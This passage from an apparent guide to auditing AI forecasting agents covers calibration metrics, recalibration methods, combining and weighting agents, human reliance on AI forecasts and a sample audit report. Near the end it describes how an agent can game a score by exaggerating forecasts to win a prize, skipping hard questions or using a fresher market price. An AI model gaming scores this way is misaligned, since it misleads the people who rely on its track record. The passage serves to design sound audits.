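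All four agents also appeared underconfident about the result they considered most likely, as did the market, whose favourites won 78% of the time when the odds gave them a probability of about 62%. One tournament with few upsets could produce this pattern by chance. Gemini had the lowest ECE, at 6.8 points, and Claude the highest, at 11.6, but with so few matches a calibrated agent could easily have an ECE in this range. Gemini also had the worst Brier score of the four, so its lower ECE did not mean its forecasts were more accurate.

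Seeing the odds did not ensure that an agent used them well. Each agent also placed virtual bets. Claude cited the odds every time, but it bet against the favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 18% of the money it staked. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any agent made. The paper states that betting against the favourite lost money for all four agents, but it also reports a 33% return for Grok on five such bets. Five bets are too few to tell much about Grok's judgement.

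To find out whether an agent's forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't, the firm should also run the agent without the price. News articles often quote odds, so besides removing the price from the instructions, the firm has to block market and betting sites and filter such figures out of the search results. It can then fit the logistic model from the persona test to older questions, using the market price in place of the forecast without a persona, and check on newer questions whether combining the agent's forecast with the price beats the price alone. An agent that copies the price will always fail this test because it adds no information. An agent can pass even if it scores worse than the market, provided it makes different mistakes.

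## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts

An agent with good sources may still give the wrong probabilities. Recalibration corrects them with a rule that the firm fits to past forecasts and outcomes. It can remove miscalibration (REL) but not add discrimination (RES).

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a standard correction improved the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. It barely changed any model's discrimination, which is how well it ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones. After correction, Ibis0 scored 0.171 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200, so most of the remaining gap must come from discrimination.

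### Logistic recalibration

The usual correction, also called Platt scaling, fits a straight line to log-odds:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

Here p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and logit means log-odds. This is the same line that gave a group's calibration slope, now used to correct forecasts. A program chooses the a and b that make the past outcomes most probable. The number a shifts all forecasts in the same direction, while b pulls them towards 0.5 if it is below 1 and pushes them towards 0 or 1 if it is above 1.

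In the firm's 100-forecast example, events at 90% happened 70% of the time and events at 10% happened 20% of the time. With only two stated probabilities, the line passes through both points exactly:

a + 2.197b = 0.847

a − 2.197b = −1.386

The solution is a = −0.27 and b = 0.51. The correction turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 20%, and the Brier score falls from 0.202 to 0.180. The standard errors are about 0.24 for a and 0.11 for b, so the overconfidence is clear but the shift could be due to chance. The rule also turns 80% into 61%, but the agent never forecast 80%, so that figure depends entirely on assuming a straight line.

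### Why the gain shrinks on new forecasts

The improvement of 0.022 overstates the gain to expect on new questions, because the correction partly fits chance variation in these 100 outcomes. The bias-corrected REL of 0.018 estimates the gain from a perfect correction. Sampling error in the firm's two fitted frequencies reduces that gain by about 0.004 on new questions, so the expected gain is about 0.014.

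As a rough rule, each fitted number adds 0.2 ÷ N to the expected Brier score on new data, where 0.2 is the typical variance of a single outcome and N is the number of independent forecasts. Fitting two numbers adds 0.004 with 100 forecasts and 0.0004 with 1,000. If the agent's true REL is lower than this increase, recalibration will probably make its forecasts worse.

To measure the real gain, the firm fits the correction on earlier forecasts and tests it on later ones. It might fit a and b at the end of June, using only questions settled by then, and apply them to forecasts made from July onwards. A forecast made in May that settles in August belongs in neither set. The auditor then compares the original and corrected forecasts in a paired test on the later questions. In the firm's example, this test would need about 220 questions to detect the gain four times in five, even if the frequencies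 stayed at exactly 70% and 20%.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, applied this procedure repeatedly over time. They combined language models' forecasts with those of markets, crowds or statistical models, then corrected the result. Each correction used only outcomes known when the new forecast was due, and the system made no correction until it had 150 suitable earlier forecasts. On 4,974 questions, the corrected combination had a Brier score of 0.0732, compared with 0.0757 for the outside forecasts after their own correction. On 1,173 questions from a later period, the gain was a similar 0.0023, but its 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049.

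Metaculus reports that logistic recalibration improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016, based on two quarterly tournaments (p ≈ 0.0005). If Metaculus fitted and scored the correction on the same forecasts, the figure overstates the gain on new ones, despite the low p-value. But with two fitted parameters and a few hundred questions, the overstatement would be only about 0.002. The larger doubt is whether the correction would work for later bots, which run on newer models.

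### Choosing a method

The main alternatives to logistic recalibration are temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling fits only b and sets a to zero. Isotonic regression uses the merging algorithm from CORP to replace each forecast with the observed frequency of its group. The amounts of data in the table are rules of thumb for independent forecasts, and a badly miscalibrated agent needs less.

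| Method | What it fits | Settled forecasts needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | b | About 100 | Cannot correct a lean towards "yes" |
| Logistic recalibration | a and b | A few hundred | Assumes a straight line in log-odds |
| Isotonic regression | One frequency for each merged group | 1,000 or more | Fits chance patterns, especially near 0% and 100% |

For the firm's 100 forecasts, temperature scaling gives b = 0.52, which turns 90% into 76% and 10% into 24%. The Brier score on these data is 0.182, nearly as good as with two fitted numbers. Temperature scaling also suits mixed questions, in which which outcome counts as "yes" is arbitrary. If the agent gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing, the logistic correction turns these into 70% and 20%, which don't add up to 100%. Temperature scaling sets a = 0, so its corrected probabilities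 always add up to 100%.

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs enough data to find the curve's shape. In the six-forecast example used to explain CORP, it would turn the forecasts of 70% and 90% into 100%, based on two events. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found a milder version of this problem when they applied a flexible order-preserving correction to predictions of loan default. The correction helped a simple logistic model, but for an average of two models it worsened the Brier score on new cases from 0.17 to 0.18 and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily, from 0.52 to 0.75.

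The choice of correction method may hardly matter when there is plenty of data. When Tiwari and colleagues corrected the outside forecasts alone, isotonic regression scored 0.07556 and logistic recalibration 0.07573. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) applies isotonic regression and temperature scaling to models that classify reports of political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. Those models label events that have already happened, so even a clear difference between the two methods would be weak evidence about forecasts.

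Forecasts can have a low calibration error after correction and still not be useful. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted several corrections on 1,000 labelled texts for each of nine datasets. Logistic recalibration often cut a version of ECE from over 40 points to under 3, yet the Brier scores stayed high. This happens when a model's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because the fitted slope b is then close to zero and nearly every case is given the base rate. The paper recommends temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of cases, but logistic recalibration also does this when b is positive.

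The firm can also cap forecasts without fitting anything. Murphy's agent never submits a probability below 2% or above 98%. If an agent says 100%, a cap at 98% raises its Brier score by 0.0004 when the event happens and lowers it by about 0.04 when it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than one in a hundred of these 100% forecasts is wrong, for instance because the agent misread the question.

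### One correction or several

A separate correction for each agent fits that agent's faults better but is estimated from less data. With five agents and 1,000 forecasts in total, sampling error adds about 0.0004 to the expected Brier score under one shared logistic correction and 0.002 under five separate ones. Separate corrections are therefore better only if their closer fit lowers the score by more than 0.0016. For that, the ideal corrections for individual agents must differ from the shared one by more than 4 percentage points on a typical forecast, since 0.04² = 0.0016. Until the firm finds differences of that size in its record, it should use one correction for all agents.

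Shrinkage is a compromise between one shared fit and separate fits for each source. Tiwari and colleagues fitted their combination weights once for all questions and once for each source of outside forecasts, then took a weighted average of the two fits. The source's own fit got a weight of n ÷ (n + 50), where n is the source's number of settled questions, so the two fits counted equally at 50 questions. This improved the Brier score by 0.0011 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0019) compared with the shared fit alone. The firm could shrink a and b in the same way.

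The case for giving each group its own a is strongest when base rates differ greatly between groups. In an earlier version of *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy explains that his source-specific corrections avoid pulling extreme forecasts too far towards 50% where base rates are skewed. For example, a shared correction with b = 0.5 and a = 0 turns a 2% forecast into 12.5%. If a source's questions concern events that do happen 2% of the time, this adds 0.011 to the Brier score. A negative a for that source would prevent most of the increase.

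### Probabilities read from inside the model

A correction that uses only the stated probabilities and keeps them in order can't improve how forecasts rank events, but one that uses more information can. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts. Applied to Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised the AUC from 72.3% to 74.2%. The AUC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't.

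The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, are another possible source of information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take these numbers as input without altering the model. The probes estimated the chance that a forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had correctly answered an open question, such as where a court hearing would take place.

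The model's stated probabilities were overconfident. Answers it gave about a 93% chance of being right were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.3 points to 4.4. It was also better calibrated than the stated probabilities on questions from other news sources, though on Al Jazeera questions its ECE was still 14.0 points, compared with 17.8 for the stated probabilities. The main test used 3,020 answers to only about 300 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of several points.

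The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of known outcomes and the stated probabilities were uncorrected. Both had an AUC of 0.76, so an ordinary logistic correction of the stated probabilities might have done as well. Sarfati and colleagues tested corrected stated probabilities separately, on mathematics problems. For one of two models, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than the probe (12.5 points against 14.3), although the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

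Results from two other models are better evidence that activations contain extra information. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe raised the AUC on forecasting questions from 0.69 to 0.78, and it kept a clear advantage after the researchers excluded runs in which the model had already stated a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero after a similar exclusion, but the ECE on the full test had fallen from 28.7 points to 5.4. Training such probes requires access to the model's internals, which sellers of closed models generally don't provide. It also requires many known outcomes. The researchers trained the GLM probes on 3,945 questions, each answered three times.

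### Why averages need their own correction

The average of the news and dataset agents was too cautious, although each agent was calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a more extreme example, in which two agents each forecast either 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both forecast 25%, always happens when both forecast 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each agent is calibrated by itself, but events with an average forecast of 75% happen every time.

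The reason is general. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts. The covariance of an average is simply the average of the covariances, but

Variance of the average forecast = average variance of the forecasters − average variance between them

Whenever calibrated forecasters disagree, the variance of their average forecast is therefore smaller than its covariance with the outcome. In the example, the variance is 0.031 and the covariance is 0.0625, so the observed frequencies are twice as far from 50% as the average forecasts.

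The firm should push an average further from 50% when the forecasters' evidence overlaps less. When the news and dataset agents both forecast 80%, their independent evidence justified 94%, which requires b = 2. If they had relied on the same evidence, 80% would still have been right. Five runs of one model with the same articles share nearly all their evidence, so their average needs little or no push.

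Averaging moves forecasts towards the middle, so if the individual agents are overconfident, their average may not need pushing outwards. The firm should average first, then fit b to the averages, and push outwards only if b is clearly above 1 on later questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that logistic recalibration of the mean forecast gave the best Brier score among the statistical methods it compared. The largest improvements came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

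Using a fixed value of b to push forecasts away from 50% can make them worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested b = √3, a value borrowed from earlier work, which turns 70% into 81%. The Brier score of the averaged forecasts worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error in their sum rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

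Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities mildly pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. The ordinary average of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 91%. Murphy found a small improvement from this method when he combined five runs of his agent. He also tried a rule that would pull the result towards 50% when the runs disagreed, but the best setting under cross-validation, which tests a rule on questions left out of the fit, was no pull.

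### When a correction stops working

A correction can reflect the conditions of the period in which the firm fitted it. Suppose an agent overrates the chance of rate cuts in a year when most central banks hold their rates. The fit gives a = −0.6 and b = 1, which turns 70% into 56%. The next year the banks start cutting, and events that the agent puts at 70% happen 75% of the time. The original forecasts are now 5 points too low, and the corrected ones are 19 points too low.

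The same can happen between places. In Muki and Owolabi's study, Llama 3.2 3B correctly classified 79% of the events in Nigeria but only 69% in Cameroon. If its confidence were equally high in both countries, a correction fitted in Nigeria would leave it about 10 points overconfident in Cameroon. Each correction should therefore list the regimes in its fitting data, and the firm should treat corrected forecasts outside those regimes as untested.

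Model updates can invalidate a correction more abruptly. Suppose the provider of the firm's overconfident agent releases a version that is perfectly calibrated and gives the same mix of 90% and 10% forecasts. If the firm keeps the old correction, it changes the 90% forecasts to 70% and the 10% forecasts to 20%. The Brier score worsens by 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.022, the same amount by which the correction had improved the score on the old version's record.

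The firm should store the original probability, the corrected one and the version of the correction in every row, so that it can score both and undo the change. When a model changes, the firm can run the old and new versions on the same open questions for an early sign of whether the correction still fits. If the new version's forecasts are much closer to 50%, the old correction is probably too strong. A back-test can supply a provisional replacement within hours, but if information from after the forecast date leaks into it, the agent will look more accurate than it is in live use. The fitted b will then be too high, and the live forecasts will remain overconfident.

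## Turning audit results into trust

Suppose an action costs 80 and pays 100 if an event happens. If the event has probability q, the firm's expected gain is

100q − 80

so the action is worthwhile only if the probability is above 80%. When an agent states 90%, the firm expects to gain 10. If events the agent puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time, the firm loses 10 on average.

### What a decision can tolerate

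A 90% forecast can be 10 points too high before this action starts to lose money. A 95% forecast can be 15 points too high, but an 82% forecast only 2. Below 80%, the costly errors are forecasts that are too low. If events forecast at 75% happen 85% of the time, the firm forgoes an average gain of 5 each time it stays out. An agent that forecasts 30% when it should forecast 50% costs this firm nothing, because the firm would stay out either way.

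REL counts all these errors, whether or not they change a decision. Suppose the payoff is still 100, but the cost could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. An agent that says 90% instead of 70% misleads the firm only when the cost is between 70 and 90, which is a fifth of the time, and the average loss is then 10. Over all possible costs, the loss averages 2. In general it is

Average loss = payoff × (stated probability − true probability)² ÷ 2

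REL is therefore a sensible summary for a vendor whose clients face many different decisions. A firm with one recurring decision should look at the calibration curve near its break-even point.

### A rule for relying on an agent

When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, its engineer Ben Wilson said that people need to understand when they can rely on AI forecasts. For the firm, that depends on the group and the decision. The firm can let an agent's forecast trigger an action on its own if, after shrinkage, the whole interval for how often such events happen lies above the break-even probability for that action.

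In the hierarchical model, agent C has a log-odds effect of −0.40 (90% interval −0.65 to −0.15), so events that C puts at 90% should happen about 86% of the time, with an interval from 82% to 89%. The whole interval is above 80%, so the firm can rely on C's 90% forecasts even though C is overconfident. In volatile markets the combined effect was −0.65. If its interval runs from −1.00 to −0.30, events that C puts at 90% should happen 82% of the time, with an interval from 77% to 87%. C fails the test in those markets because the interval extends below 80%.

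An estimate of 82% is above 80%, so the action gains 2 on average, and that is enough for a risk-neutral firm to take a single small bet that someone has checked. The interval is the test for letting the agent act without supervision, because the error in the estimate is common to every bet in the group. If the true figure is 77%, the firm loses 3 on each bet, and making more bets increases the total loss instead of averaging it out.

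If an agent fails the test, two of the firm's four options are to correct its forecasts or to combine it with a forecaster that has different information. Correction is an option if the interval lies entirely below the break-even point and the agent still separates likely events from unlikely ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which is also in Good Judgment's commercial interest.

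The third option is for a person to review each forecast. Suppose half of the events that an agent puts at 90% have a 95% chance and the other half a 65% chance. The average chance is 80%, so acting on all of them gains nothing. A reviewer who could tell the two halves apart would act only on the first and gain an average of 15 on each event in it, or 7.5 per forecast reviewed. If a review costs more than that, the firm should take the fourth option and decline to act. It should also decline when it has no record and nobody with relevant knowledge.

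### Weighting agents by track record

A firm that combines forecasts from several agents has to decide how much weight to give each one. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out in 1991 for panels of human experts, every expert first answers "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The calibration score is the p-value from a test of whether the expert is calibrated. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for more concentrated forecasts, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. Without the information score, an expert who always gives the base rate would do very well.

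Weights based on p-values can differ drastically between agents. The firm's overconfident agent had a p-value of about 0.00006, and the calibrated agent with ten values had one of about 0.2, so the calibrated agent would get about 3,000 times the weight before the information score is applied. The overconfident agent may still be the better one to use after correction. An agent with few forecasts also passes a calibration test easily, so the method is fair only if all agents answer the same seed questions.

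David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a different measure in 2015. They compare the crowd's score with and without each member, keep only the members who improve it, and weight them in proportion to the improvement. This rewards forecasters who know something the others don't, but it can produce very poor weights for a small group of AI agents when some are nearly copies of each other.

Suppose agents A and B give identical forecasts, and C is less accurate but makes partly different mistakes. Suppose also that the average product of A's and C's errors is 0.12.

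| Agent | Brier score | Improvement from including it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.0006 | 3% |
| B | 0.160 | 0.0006 | 3% |
| C | 0.180 | 0.0156 | 93% |

Removing A changes little because B remains, so C gets nearly all the weight. The weighted forecast scores 0.172, worse than A alone. A simple average of the three forecasts scores 0.144. If the firm first merges A and B into one agent, the weights become 70% and 30%, and the score is 0.145. Two personas on the same model can cause this problem, so the firm should merge near-copies before it calculates any weights.

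Equal weights are hard to beat when agents are similar. For two agents, let w be the weight on the first, w* the best possible weight, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. Then

Brier score = best possible score + (w − w*)² × D

If the agents typically differ by 10 points, D is 0.01. Equal weights then raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, even if the best weight is 70%. Estimating the weight from N independent questions adds about 0.2 ÷ N to the score, as with any fitted number. With 100 questions, a fitted weight beats equal weights only if the best weight is above 95% or below 5%. With 1,000 questions, the best weight has to be above 64% or below 36%.

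### Bot teams and pairs of weaker models

The summer 2026 tournament shows how much the choice of team members can matter. The ten-bot team trailed the professionals by 0.26 points a question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. The median gives every bot an equal vote, and a large field may contain many similar bots. In the spring tournament, for example, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots itself.

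The meaning of the gap of nearly 12 points depends on which questions Metaculus used to choose the ten bots. If it ranked them on earlier questions, the gap is a fair measure of what selection achieves. If it ranked them on the same questions used for the comparison, some of the gap is luck. Among 274 equally skilled bots, the top ten would score on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 11 points if luck alone produced a standard deviation of 5 points. The two team scores alone don't show which questions Metaculus used for the ranking.

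A firm has to choose its team before the outcomes are known, and past ranks are an unreliable guide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the humans and two of the AIs in the top ten of the spring Metaculus Cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest. A sound test would choose the team using one season's results and score it on the next season's.

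In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models can together beat a stronger one. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, in 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. For each pair of weaker models, they fitted two weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model.

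The firm might not have been able to pick that pair in advance, because Peng and colleagues identified both the strongest model and the best pair from the test results, and the largest group had 136 pairs to choose from. With fitted weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% with a simple average. Adding more models hardly helped. The number of successful groups was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

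The fitted weights need not add up to 1, so they can adjust the combined probability as well as divide credit between models. In one group from a check with at least 4,000 shared questions, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.52 and Mistral Large 0.14. If both models say 90%, the combined forecast is about 60%. The pair scored 0.148, against 0.177 for the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, but the formula had corrected the pair's probabilities and not Claude 3 Opus's. Peng and colleagues tested correction without pairing and conclude that it can't generally explain the gains, but they corrected only the weaker models in that test. The firm should therefore correct its strongest agent before comparing it with any combination.

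A rule can have the better Brier score and still never recommend a profitable action. These formulas, for example, would be useless for the action that costs 80. In all nine groups of the larger check, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so even two forecasts of 100% could not produce a combined forecast above 80%.

### How people respond to an AI's confidence

De Neufville thinks the real challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. When a person reviews an agent's forecasts, the result depends on how that person reacts to the numbers.

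*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether people learn from such numbers. The 300 participants, recruited online, judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. For the next 100, they saw an image classifier's prediction instead of the right answer, and they knew the classifier was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged 180 images with no help or feedback, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

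Three groups of 100 saw the same classifier's predictions in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate classifier and had a REL of 0.036. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly near 0% or 100% and had a REL of 0.005. The third saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

| Predictions shown | Participants' REL before | Change afterwards |
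|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | −0.020 (95% interval −0.030 to −0.011) |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | Essentially none |
| Categories only | 0.067 | Essentially none |

Only the group that saw the miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring a small overall bias, events the group put at 90% happened about 65% of the time before and about 77% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but anyone who paid 80 to act on those 90% judgments would still have lost money.

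The participants had mainly learned to be less certain about everything, not which cells were hard to classify. Their discrimination improved by 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups, and all three groups classified about 3 percentage points more cells correctly than before. The classifier's caution happened to correct the participants' overconfidence, and the experiment did not test an overconfident classifier. A cautious display might harm people who are already too cautious.

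Some of the measured REL is noise, because each person made only 100 to 120 judgments, split across five bins. Even a calibrated person would have a measured REL of about 0.008 on average, but this noise affects all three groups and can't explain the difference between them. A greater concern is that the result may not carry over to analysts who forecast policy, because the participants were novices at a visual task and were tested within an hour or so of the training.

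The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues (not the Polymarket researchers) that shows how a confident AI can do harm. People's confidence in their own judgments drifted towards the AI's average confidence, which worsened calibration for the overconfident majority. A different display may be best for decisions made while the AI is present. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people made more accurate decisions when the AI's advice was more extreme than its accuracy justified, because they trusted it more.

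A good track record does not guarantee trust either. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human.

The firm should therefore show its decision-makers the corrected probability, not one toned down to teach them caution, and measure how they use it. Each analyst can record a forecast before seeing the agent's and another one afterwards:

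Reliance = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (agent's forecast − first forecast)

An analyst who moves from 60% to 80% after seeing the agent's forecast of 90% has a reliance of two-thirds. If reliance is as high in groups where the agent forecasts badly as in groups where it forecasts well, the review adds work without catching errors.

### Carrying trust over to new questions

Most published track records cover questions that resolve within months, and people disagree about how far the results apply to other questions. Metaculus describes FutureEval as measuring "decision-relevant forecasting ability" across subjects from health to geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute treats likely parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as a sign that AI is closing the gap with elite human forecasters.

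Good Judgment doubts that such results transfer to its clients' problems. It notes that the Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records can settle both, whereas clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with few precedents. This is a reason to expect different results, but it doesn't show that AI systems do worse than people on clients' questions, because sparse data makes those questions hard for people too.

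Long-range forecasts are the hardest to check because a record of two-year forecasts takes more than two years to build, and by then the firm will probably have replaced the model. Some evidence suggests that human skill holds up at longer horizons. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters separated events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. That finding concerns discrimination in people, and models may not behave the same way, since Merrill and colleagues found a reversal between short and long measles forecasts.

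A long-range event often depends on several earlier ones, and an agent that is calibrated on each of these may still be miscalibrated on the final event. Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for the steps of an agent's task. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if two countries ratify it, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If the decisions are independent, the treaty has a 64% chance. If the same pressures make both governments always decide alike, it has an 80% chance. An agent that is perfectly calibrated on each country could therefore misjudge the treaty's chance by 16 percentage points.

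Conditional questions, such as "If the tariff bill passes, will inflation exceed 3%?", provide even less evidence. If the condition holds one time in five, only 20 of 100 questions can be scored.

They can also mislead when the condition is the firm's own choice. Suppose demand is strong half the time. Companies buy a supplier in 80% of strong periods and 20% of weak ones, and the supplier's sales rise in 90% of strong periods and 30% of weak ones, whether or not anyone buys it. Sales then rise after 78% of purchases and in 42% of cases without one. An agent that gives these figures is perfectly calibrated, yet the purchase has no effect on sales. At 78%, a purchase that costs 70 and pays 100 if sales rise looks attractive, but a firm that buys for reasons unrelated to demand will see sales rise only 60% of the time and lose money on average.

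An old model version's record is partial evidence about how well a new version is calibrated. Suppose the old version's probabilities were 3 points too high, measured on so much data that sampling error is negligible, and the changes in bias from past updates had a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval for the new version's bias then runs from 7 points too low to 13 points too high, which is too wide if the largest acceptable bias is 10 points. If 80 independent forecasts by the new version show the same bias of 3 points, the upper limit falls to just under 10.

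Public results can help set these expectations. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions, so a firm can see whether a new model forecasts better than its predecessor. Those results are still weak evidence of how the new model will respond to the firm's own personas and sources.

### Rewards that distort forecasts

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. A prize for first place can favor exaggeration. Suppose a contest has 50 independent questions, each about an event with a 70% chance, and 100 entrants all honestly say 70%. They tie, so each has a 1% chance of winning a draw for the prize. Another entrant says 80% every time. This worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22, but they beat everyone else if at least 38 of the events happen, which has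 a probability of 22%.

Real entrants don't all agree, so the advantage would be smaller. But the Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck can easily decide the top places. The Cup divides its $5,000 prize for humans in proportion to points, which weakens the incentive to gamble for first place, though the winner still gets the publicity.

Betting profits have the same problem. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Multiplying money about 55,000 times normally requires betting a large share of it repeatedly, and people who tried this and lost don't appear among the top returns. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% from June on a $100,000 portfolio, a result that is easier to compare with an ordinary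 investment.

The firm can create the same incentive without a prize. If it runs twenty agents and keeps only the best scorer each quarter, it will tend to keep agents whose exaggerated forecasts happened to come true. It should instead choose agents by shrunken paired differences in score, then check the winner's calibration slope on new questions.

An agent can also improve its average Brier score by skipping hard questions. If it scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.20 on an equal number of hard ones, answering only the easy ones improves its average from 0.125 to 0.05. Rankings based on total points instead favor entrants who answer more questions. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, one of Metaculus's bots came 37th of 551 entrants, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that it was also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone ahead of it was therefore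 in that active group, and most of the other 500 entrants may have answered too few questions to compete.

One remedy for both faults is to assign every question and score any skipped question as if the agent had repeated the market price, so that skipping neither gains nor loses anything relative to the market. The price must be from the moment of the forecast. According to *The Copier Line*, the price shown to forecasters on ForecastBench is ten days old by the due date, so an agent could beat it by looking up the current price.

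### A sample audit report

The report below is for an invented agent. Each group's percentage is an estimate, after shrinkage and with a 95% interval, of how often events happen when the agent gives them a 90% chance.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Agent | forecast-model-4.2, build of 14 August 2026; median of five runs; "cautious economist"; news search and inflation dataset, no market price |
| Record | Live forecasts from September 2026 to January 2027; the firm assigned 640 questions, of which 22 had no forecast after failed runs, 18 were void and 600 count |
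| Independent evidence | 150 clusters of four questions, with a correlation of 0.33 within clusters; effective sample size 300 |
| Brier score | 0.165 = 0.240 (UNC) + 0.010 (REL) − 0.085 (RES), corrected for bias |
| Comparison with the market | On 400 questions with a price, agent 0.168 and market 0.160; difference 0.008 (−0.003 to 0.019) |
| Decision | Costs 80, pays 100; a 90% forecast can be up to 10 points too high |
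| Central banks, up to 90 days (240 forecasts) | 90% (85% to 93%). Rely on the agent unaided |
| Legislation, up to 90 days (200 forecasts) | 71% (61% to 79%). Correct the forecasts and test the correction on new questions; do not act on a stated 90% |
| Share indices, up to 90 days (140 forecasts) | 85% (77% to 90%). Combine with the market price and review before acting |
| All subjects, over 90 days (20 forecasts) | 83% (68% to 92%). Do not act on the agent's forecast alone |
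| Conditional questions | No record. Decline |
| New 80% forecast of a rate cut | Estimated chance 79% (72% to 85%). Act unaided only if the action costs less than 72 |
| Human review | Analysts' reliance is 0.6 on central banks and 0.6 on legislation, so they are not allowing for the agent's weaker record on legislation |
| Incentives | The firm assigns all questions and pays the builder a fixed fee |
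| Valid until | 31 July 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions or sources change or a calibration alarm sounds |
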